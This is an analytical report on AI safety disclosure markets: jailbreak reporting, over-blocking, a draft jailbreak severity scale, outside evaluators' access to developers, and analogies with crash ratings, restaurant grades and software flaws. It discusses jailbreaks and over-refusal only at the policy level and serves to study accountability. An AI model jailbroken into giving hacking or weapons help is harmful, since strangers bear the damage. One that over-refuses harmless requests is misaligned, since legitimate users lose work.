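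The comparison would also have to report over-blocking. A model that refuses every question about chemistry is hard to jailbreak for help with chemical weapons, but it is useless to a chemist. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than its earlier models, meaning its filters block many harmless or low-risk requests in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. If a test reported only jailbreaks, any developer could improve its result by widening the margin, and customers would discover the over-blocking after buying the product.

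A developer can't easily run such a comparison itself, and an independent researcher who tries may violate developers' usage policies, which prohibit trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An organisation like FAR.AI, which already works with many developers, could do it if those developers all gave it the same access and let it publish the results side by side.

### A draft scale for severity

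The severity scale is the part of this that has advanced furthest. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and graders score each one on four axes.

| Axis | What graders ask | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
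| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack? | A lot | Very little, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of it? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or might as well be |

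Graders add the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability automatically gets a 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Graders can raise the level afterwards, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result, although one that wanted a low level could still score the jailbreak too leniently on each axis.

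Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones, and a developer that reported 20 low ones would have a much less serious problem than a developer that reported one critical one. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing developers than a simple count, which would make the first developer look worse.

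Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because attackers can now detect Log4Shell with any security scanner.

That is useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it makes the scale awkward for comparing developers. The same weakness can score higher in a more capable model because that model can help an attacker more. A developer's scores could also improve without any change to its safeguards, because other tools caught up. The discoverability score could mislead buyers even more. A jailbreak scores lower while its finder keeps it secret, so a developer that requires its researchers to keep their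 findings secret can expect lower scores than one that lets them publish. Secrecy does reduce attackers' opportunities, but buyers can't infer from the lower scores that the safeguards are better.

Anthropic presents the scale mainly as a way for developers and governments to discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms, and says it is an early draft. Anthropic names no outside body to do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join in and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and the developer to publish how often its leaders overrule the expert.

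### Two scorecards

Some outside organisations already compare developers, but neither of the best-known comparisons measures how hard a model is to jailbreak. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. The index also gives points for disclosure whatever its content, so IBM's score doesn't mean that its models are the safest.

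The 2025 index offers some evidence on whether unraveling is occurring among AI developers. It scored five companies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, and they ended up in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, buyers aren't rewarding extra transparency enough to cause unraveling.

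The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of outside experts grade developers' safety practices. In its Summer 2026 Safety Index, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" (elicitation is getting a model to show the most it can do) and "little external input". The grades could give a buyer a reason to prefer any of the top three to Meta or SpaceXAI, but not to choose among the three, even though Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme while Anthropic has an open channel for one kind.

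### Letting an evaluator inside

Buyers who can't evaluate a developer's claims might rely on somebody who can. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 American users of AI tools. Security and privacy information rarely influenced which tool they first adopted, and they often found it incomplete or not credible. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them, ten of whom took it as a sign of better protection. Participants wanted independent evaluations, among other things. The sample was small, and the questions weren't about jailbreaks. The participants were also individuals, and a company with its own security staff may well choose more carefully, though it would have much the same documents to work from.

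Anthropic now has an arrangement that could supply such evaluations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

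Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to the terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

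These terms are far better than a bounty hunter's, and they seem to have taken some negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, according to Reuters' sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over the full text of reports.

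METR has published three relevant documents since the announcement, all from work that began earlier and is separate from the new arrangement. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's check before publication.

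The other two appeared on 5 November and are a better test, because Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. After 11 weeks of work, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

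Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in an X post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both may be true, but readers can't tell how much was withheld for each reason.

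In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's publication of a view that was uncomfortable for the company is the most encouraging part of the episode. Readers still have to trust METR, which is easier than trusting the seller because METR doesn't take payment for this work, although it depends on developers for access and free use of their models. According to Infobae, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator.

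Buyers will find little about jailbreaks in these three documents, which cover models' own misbehaviour and the automation of research. The most relevant outside review is probably by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA reported that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator and needs the company's approval to publish.

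The reviews also don't make it easy to compare companies. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". That may have helped to get four rivals to take part, but buyers need comparisons most.

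OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

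Outside evaluators examine both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different terms and without a common set of tests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so buyers may trust its neutrality less than that of a non-profit that takes no fee.

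### What developers can publish without helping attackers

Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak online before the developer fixes it, anyone can use it to get dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking. They object to secrecy that continues after the danger has passed, or that covers much more than the jailbreak itself.

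Buyers would find it useful to know who tested a model and for how long, which harms the testers tried to get help with, how serious the successful jailbreaks were, and how many days the developer took to fix each one. They don't need the text of the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest limiting non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed.

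Secrecy can also help attackers. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but under the current agreements it isn't clear that someone who reports one to OpenAI may also warn Google. One developer might then fix the flaw while others remain exposed to any criminal who finds it independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers warn other developers and report to governments. Researchers unhappy with the official channels may also publish their jailbreaks, as many researchers already do on X.

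In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected developer at once. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, although developers can choose whether to engage. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how seriously, and how long the fixes took. The frequency of jailbreaks would have the same problem as the counts from A and B, because more people try to break a popular model. Severity and time to a fix would be more informative.

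How soon researchers can safely publish even a general account of a jailbreak depends on whether developers can fix it properly. In ordinary software, a patch usually fixes a specific flaw, so security researchers could agree to wait a few months before publishing. If Google is right that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, a description of the technique could be useful to attackers for much longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The answer probably varies, and Anthropic's draft scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. It might be wise to withhold those techniques indefinitely. The number of hours spent testing and days a flaw has gone unfixed would still be fairly safe to publish, although attackers might use them to choose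 which model to try first.

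## What disclosure did in the markets for cars, restaurants and software

Published crash tests pushed carmakers to build safer cars, so Daniela Amodei's comparison has some support. But the influential tests came from governments, motoring organisations and insurers, and leading carmakers attacked some of those tests. Ford's 1956 safety campaign is the closest case to the one she described, in which a carmaker uses its own crash research to win customers, and people still disagree about whether the campaign failed.

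### Ford's 1956 campaign

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, describes research at Cornell University which found that being thrown out of a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many American drivers in the early 1950s thought it was best to be thrown clear. Ford put a set of safety features called Lifeguard into its 1956 cars. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly on impact and a safer mirror were standard. Buyers could add seat belts and interior padding for $25, or the padding alone for $16.

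Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures with pictures comparing crashed Fords and Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. A month after the launch, almost 60% of car owners in a national survey understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford. General Motors (GM), the maker of Chevrolet, had decided not to offer seat belts, but it had reversed that decision by late autumn 1955.

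Then Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, with new styling while Ford's cars had hardly changed. In late January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicity staff to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements didn't mention it. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford, a museum, similarly notes in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* that selling safety did not mean increased car sales.

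Ronan thinks the industry drew the wrong lesson. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ronan's figures for the fall in total sales that year are inconsistent, so the shares are a better guide. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence of a sales disaster. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but nobody knows how many Fords would have sold with the same dated styling and ordinary advertisements.

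Sales of the optional equipment are more direct evidence of demand. Ford reported that 45% of its 1956 cars had padding and that one buyer in seven ordered belts, although Ronan also cites a count of 11% for belts. In the first year each was offered, 25% of buyers had ordered an automatic transmission, 6% tinted glass and 4% power steering. This comparison somewhat overstates demand for the safety features, because an automatic transmission cost far more than $16. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that firms that had been supplying about 50 belt buckles a month suddenly had orders for 1,000 a day, so some buyers who wanted belts probably couldn't get them.

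Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* stresses instead that most people didn't want to spend money on belts and a padded dashboard. That is also true, and consistent with Ronan. A seventh of Ford's customers was a market worth having, even though the rest bought cars without belts. The episode gives some support to the claim that safety can win customers for one firm, but much less to the claim that it makes the whole market safe.

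Ronan also repeats the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's accusation that GM executives pressed Ford to drop the campaign because talk of crashes would put people off driving altogether. If Nader was right, GM first matched Ford's seat belts and then tried to end its safety campaign.

Buyers who did want seat belts couldn't tell good ones from bad. In early 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. Those that failed included belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. An attempt to agree a common standard had already collapsed, partly because the carmakers' trade association opposed it.

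Ford's campaign is also an imperfect test of candour, because Ford advertised improvements rather than admitting faults. Its pictures of wrecked cars resembled Amodei's crash-test film, but Ford chose which wrecks to show.

### Crash ratings from outside the industry

The US government started publishing comparable results more than twenty years later. Its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began crashing cars from the 1979 model year into a barrier at 35 miles an hour under its New Car Assessment Program. In Consumer Federation of America's *New Government Auto Safety Ratings Will Bring About Safer Vehicles* (2015), Jack Gillis, who managed the agency's first booklet of results, recalled the reasoning that buyers who knew one car was demonstrably safer "would vote with their dollars", and manufacturers would have to improve.

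The booklet, *The Car Book*, listed every result by make and model. After the agency offered it free on a popular television talk show, 450,000 viewers asked for a copy, according to a first-hand account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme. This is good evidence that people wanted the information, but not that it changed which cars they bought.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, identified four similar programmes besides NHTSA's. Australia, Europe and Japan each had one, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, ran the fourth. Insurers have an unusually good reason to want accurate results, because they pay for many of the injuries. All the programmes aimed to inform consumers and encourage manufacturers to make safer vehicles.

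Carmakers in Europe had long crash-tested their own cars, but their tests weren't standardised and they didn't publish the results, according to the motoring site Newcarnet. The only common requirement was a basic legal test. Euro NCAP, backed by the British, Swedish and Dutch governments and the international motoring federation FIA, published its first ratings, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four for protecting the people inside. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100 got one.

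Carmakers responded by attacking the tests. The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) reports that they claimed cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass, and that nobody could make a four-star car. Volvo's S40 got four stars five months later. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in 2001. Critics suggested that five stars was too much to expect of a small car, but the Renault Modus got five in 2004. According to the European Commission, manufacturers increasingly treated five stars as the goal for every new model.

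The Rover 100 is the best-known example of buyers punishing a bad crash-test result. Its sales collapsed and Rover withdrew it within about six months, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* also says the result put buyers off and led to the withdrawal. The car was an ageing design, a renamed Metro, so Rover may have been going to drop it soon anyway. The four rivals with two stars stayed on sale. Buyers seem to have avoided the worst car without worrying much about mediocre ones, yet manufacturers went on to improve cars that had been selling well. They might have feared coming last next time, or wanted to put the stars in their advertisements.

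It is harder to show how many lives this saved. Euro NCAP puts the figure for its first 20 years at more than 78,000, which *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* repeats. That estimate deserves some caution, because Euro NCAP is judging its own achievements and because laws, roads and drivers' habits changed over the same period. The same article reports that in Latin America the best-selling Chevrolet Onix went from zero stars to five in less than a decade. Car safety laws there are generally weak, so tougher laws are a less likely explanation for the improvement.

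A crash rating can save lives only if cars that do well in the test also do well on the road. Death rates alone can't show this, because cautious people may choose safer cars and drive them less. Kahane (1994), in a study for NHTSA, avoided this problem by comparing the two drivers, both wearing seat belts, in each of 396 head-on collisions. On average, the driver of the car with the better test score was less likely to die.

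A rating based on a single test can still mislead buyers. Most severe injuries happen in crashes less violent than NHTSA's frontal test, and a manufacturer can tune a car's belts and airbags to that test without protecting people much better in those crashes. Ratings also become less useful over time. Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credited the programme with getting manufacturers to compete on safety, but complained that it had stalled and produced "starflation". If nearly every car has a top rating, buyers can't use it to choose and manufacturers have no reason to improve further.

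The first European tests also exposed a gap in pedestrian protection, which matters for the coverage premise. Euro NCAP rated seven cars on how well they protected pedestrians, and none scored more than two points, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Carmakers had apparently given little thought to people outside the car, who had no say in which car the driver bought. In the United States, when NHTSA reviewed its programme in 2007, Joan Claybrook was still asking it to add a pedestrian test (*Testimony of Joan Claybrook on Suggestions for Enhancements*).

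Buyers learned that Rover's car was dangerous from Euro NCAP rather than from Rover. Euro NCAP ran the same test on all seven cars and published the results whether or not the manufacturers liked them, so buyers could compare the cars without judging how honest each carmaker was. The crash-test record is therefore good evidence for standardised testing by outsiders, but only weak evidence for voluntary disclosure by sellers.

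### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants in Los Angeles are a clearer test of what publishing scores does, because inspectors had been scoring their hygiene for years before customers could see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a grade card in the window, starting in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C.

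*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the inspection scores with restaurants' sales-tax records. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, which had annual revenue of about $260,000.

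Restaurants had a clear reason to clean up, and Jin and Leslie estimate that the cards raised their scores by about 5%. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some of this improvement probably came from lenient grading. After the cards were introduced, implausibly many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Any grading scheme with a sharp cut-off tempts graders to do this, even if they are independent.

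Reputation alone had not given restaurants enough incentive to stay clean. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain provided some incentive, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. The posted grades improved hygiene significantly beyond what these incentives had achieved.

Each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule, which created an accidental experiment on voluntary disclosure. In cities that hadn't adopted it, inspectors gave restaurants the same kind of card, but owners didn't have to display it. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3% there, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't visited yet. A restaurant with a B could then hide its card and pass for one with an A. Unraveling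 stops when buyers think too well of sellers who disclose nothing, as these diners apparently did.

Yet hygiene scores rose almost as much under voluntary display as under compulsory display. A standard, official card may be enough to make firms improve even when they are allowed to hide it. Or owners may have expected their city to make display compulsory soon, as most cities did within the year. Jin and Leslie raise the second explanation themselves, and it makes the result a poor guide to a market where no such rule is coming.

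#### The dispute over hospital admissions

The most famous result of the 2003 study was Jin and Leslie's estimate that the cards had cut hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness in Los Angeles by 20%. Admissions there fell by 13.3% in 1998 while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California, and the estimate adjusts for other differences. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide that had since adopted restaurant grading. They found the health result cited in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting it.

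While planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues re-examined the California data, extending the hospital records from the original study's 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years just before the grade cards were introduced. Illness was already falling from that peak across the region in 1998, so the effect estimated by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California includes part of the outbreak's decline.

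Ho and colleagues checked this with a placebo test. They applied the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading and found almost the same "effect" there. The method also relied on the assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

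In their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison matters most because the outbreak hit Southern California, so Ho and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument.

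The cards may still have prevented some illness. In *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and colleagues note that a few outbreaks account for the vast majority of hospital admissions, so even a better-designed study could miss a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings that grades influenced where customers spent their money and raised restaurants' inspection scores, and those findings still stand. But nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. The evidence on AI could easily have the same gap, showing that customers reward better safety scores and developers earn them, while the harm itself is too rare to measure.

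A grade also has to appear where people will see it when they are choosing. When the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores that San Francisco had already been collecting, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A plain warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to receive a second.

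### Software flaws and security labels

Software resembles AI more than cars or food do, because outsiders constantly find new flaws in products that people already use. *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, by Telang and Wattal, found that when newspapers or industry sources reported such a flaw, the responsible company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion.

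A loss like this gives companies a reason to write more secure software, but also a reason to keep quiet about flaws. According to a summary of the research at MIT, *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, a company's stock price fell no less when it reported its own flaw than when an outsider did.

Suppose the $10 billion company finds a flaw that outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering. Announcing it would cost the company $60 million, while staying silent would cost $30 million on average, because the company would lose the $60 million only if outsiders found the flaw. Silence costs less unless discovery is certain or customers or courts also punish the concealment. This weakens the crash-test argument, which relies on an honest company getting some credit that an exposed one doesn't. Share prices reflect investors' judgement, though,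 and customers might be more forgiving. The losses also don't show how much investors expected to come from lost sales and how much from repairs.

Publishing software flaws seems to make companies fix them faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long companies took to release patches. At any given moment, a company that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Companies also patched more severe flaws faster.

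This could have happened without any customers switching supplier. Criminals can use a flaw once it is public, so the company has to hurry to protect its existing customers. The pressure also depends on outsiders being free to publish the flaw. AI developers whose bounty programmes forbid researchers to describe a jailbreak, even after it is fixed, have removed much of that pressure.

Some evidence suggests that consumers will pay for security when they can see it. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, recruited 180 people online and showed them labels for internet-connected household devices. The experiment rewarded people for stating what they would really pay, which makes their answers more believable than ordinary survey answers. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with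 better security and privacy.

They would pay the largest premium for a device whose maker stored their data in a form that didn't identify them. They placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, mainly because it is a nuisance to use. The protection is useful, but buyers notice the inconvenience every day and rarely see the benefit. Many AI safeguards have the same problem, since a customer notices when a model refuses a harmless request but not when it refuses a stranger's dangerous one.

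### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines, by contrast, have kept hints of danger out of their advertisements since at least the 1930s, according to research by the historian Richard Popp described in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026).

In the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am broke the taboo by advertising its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert quoted by Gioino, said the bombing finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe". Airlines still have to brief passengers on safety, but many have turned the briefing into a song or a comic film.

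The airline case is a real counterexample, but it is about advertising more than disclosure. Pan Am's mistake was promising safety before a disaster, not admitting a flaw. Airlines also have reasons to stay silent about safety that don't apply in every market. Their advertisements reach many people who are nervous about flying, and a reminder of danger may stop some of them from flying with any airline. Regulators already hold airlines to common safety rules, and passengers can't easily see any remaining differences, so an airline that raised the subject would frighten people without giving them much reason to choose it. GM allegedly complained about Ford in 1956 for much the same reason.

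A carmaker with five stars is in a better position, because most of its customers have already decided to buy a car and can see that a rival has only three. AI developers sell in both situations. A bank that has already decided to use AI is comparing suppliers, while a member of the public who distrusts the technology may take one company's warning as a reason to avoid them all. Gioino similarly argues that engineers, corporate buyers and investors see Anthropic's warnings as diligence, while the general public sees them as a threat.

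### Which conditions AI products meet

Disclosure changed behaviour in the markets for cars, restaurants and software most reliably when sellers had little control over the disclosure. AI products meet some of the conditions that made this possible.

| Condition | Where it held | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Every product faces the same test | Crash ratings, restaurant grades | Not for jailbreaks; there is only a draft severity scale for hacking |
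| Outsiders run the test and publish the result | Crash ratings, restaurant grades, many software flaws | Partly; some evaluators have access, on terms the developer has agreed |
| Sellers can't hide a bad result | Crash ratings, compulsory grade cards | Mostly not |
| Buyers see a simple result when they choose | Stars, window cards, Yelp warnings | No; system cards are long and separate from the product |
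| The harm falls on the buyer | Car occupants, diners, owners of insecure devices | Yes for errors and leaked data, mostly no for weapons or attacks on strangers |
| Sellers can improve quickly enough to gain from it | Four-star cars within months, software patches | Yes for many flaws, uncertain for jailbreaks that are hard to fix |

Some conditions matter more than others. Software companies patched flaws faster after publication even without a simple rating. But where buyers changed their choices and sellers then raised quality, especially in restaurants, there was a common scale that buyers could understand. AI products come closest to meeting the conditions on mistakes that customers can notice, such as invented facts. A standard score for those mistakes could plausibly do what a hygiene grade does for restaurants.

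Even then, one score may not suit every buyer. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that a report card for American health plans wouldn't work as well as one for restaurants. Some patients want the cheapest plan and others the best care, and the plans might change their behaviour to earn a good grade on criteria that weren't ideal. A chemical company and a school could likewise disagree about how many chemistry questions a safe model should refuse.

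AI raters would also have to update their tests much more often than crash testers. A model's safeguards change after release and attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, while a car's structure stays the same after it leaves the factory. But AI raters don't need a crash laboratory, and anyone can buy access to most leading models, much as a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer without asking its manufacturer. The main obstacle is usage policies that forbid such testing. If developers exempted qualified testers and let them publish comparable scores without approval, AI testing would be much closer to the arrangement that changed the car market.

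## Whether AI customers choose and pay for safety

Ford sold padding and seat belts as optional extras in 1956, so its orders showed how many buyers wanted them enough to pay. AI developers mostly build safeguards into the model and sell both at one price. A firm that buys Claude gets Anthropic's safeguards whether or not it wants them. Evidence of demand therefore has to come from the reasons customers give, from experiments, and from the rare customer that tries to get the model without some of its limits, as the US Department of Defense did in 2026.

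### Why businesses buy Claude

The best case that safety wins corporate buyers comes from Kahn's 2025 profile of Anthropic. Kahn reported that many business customers felt Anthropic's work had made it harder to push Claude into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech or instructions for a bioweapon. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told him that Salesforce's own customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn added that independent safety benchmarks supported their impression.

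Lobbying a supplier to change its partners takes effort, so this is better evidence than a survey answer. But Johnston was describing what his customers felt, and "secure" can mean several things. A hospital may fear that a model will leak patient records, which has little to do with whether a stranger can get it to help with a weapon. Banks and hospitals can also face legal penalties for losing people's data, so the law may account for part of what looks like a market preference for safety.

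Many businesses were buying Claude, but the sales figures don't show why they chose it. Anthropic said it had more than 300,000 business customers, and that the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in twelve months. A survey released by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. OpenAI disputed those numbers, saying it had over a million business customers. Menlo gains if firms believe that Claude leads the market, so the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors are probably a better guide. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from firms that build its models into their own products, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion.

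The other corporate customers in Kahn's profile mostly talked about what Claude could do. The design company Figma found its code "consistently impressive". IBM liked its grasp of old programming languages such as COBOL. Microsoft found it better than OpenAI's models at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models and built a system around Claude that cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. In Kahn's account, none of the four mentioned safeguards. Kahn picked these examples, so they aren't a survey, but he concluded that Claude was winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about".

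Anthropic's staff tend to treat reliability as part of safety, which makes it hard to tell which of the two attracts customers. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to just work. "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" she said. If that counts as safety, there is clearly demand for it, since every customer wants a product that works. But this is little evidence of demand for resistance to jailbreaks, which requires the model not to do what somebody asked.

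### Why sales growth can't settle the question

If 200 firms switch to a model that is better at coding, already available from their cloud provider, and harder to jailbreak, the developer's accounts will look the same whether all 200 switched for the coding or half switched for the safeguards. Distinguishing these motives would require one feature to change while the others stayed the same, but at Anthropic they all changed together.

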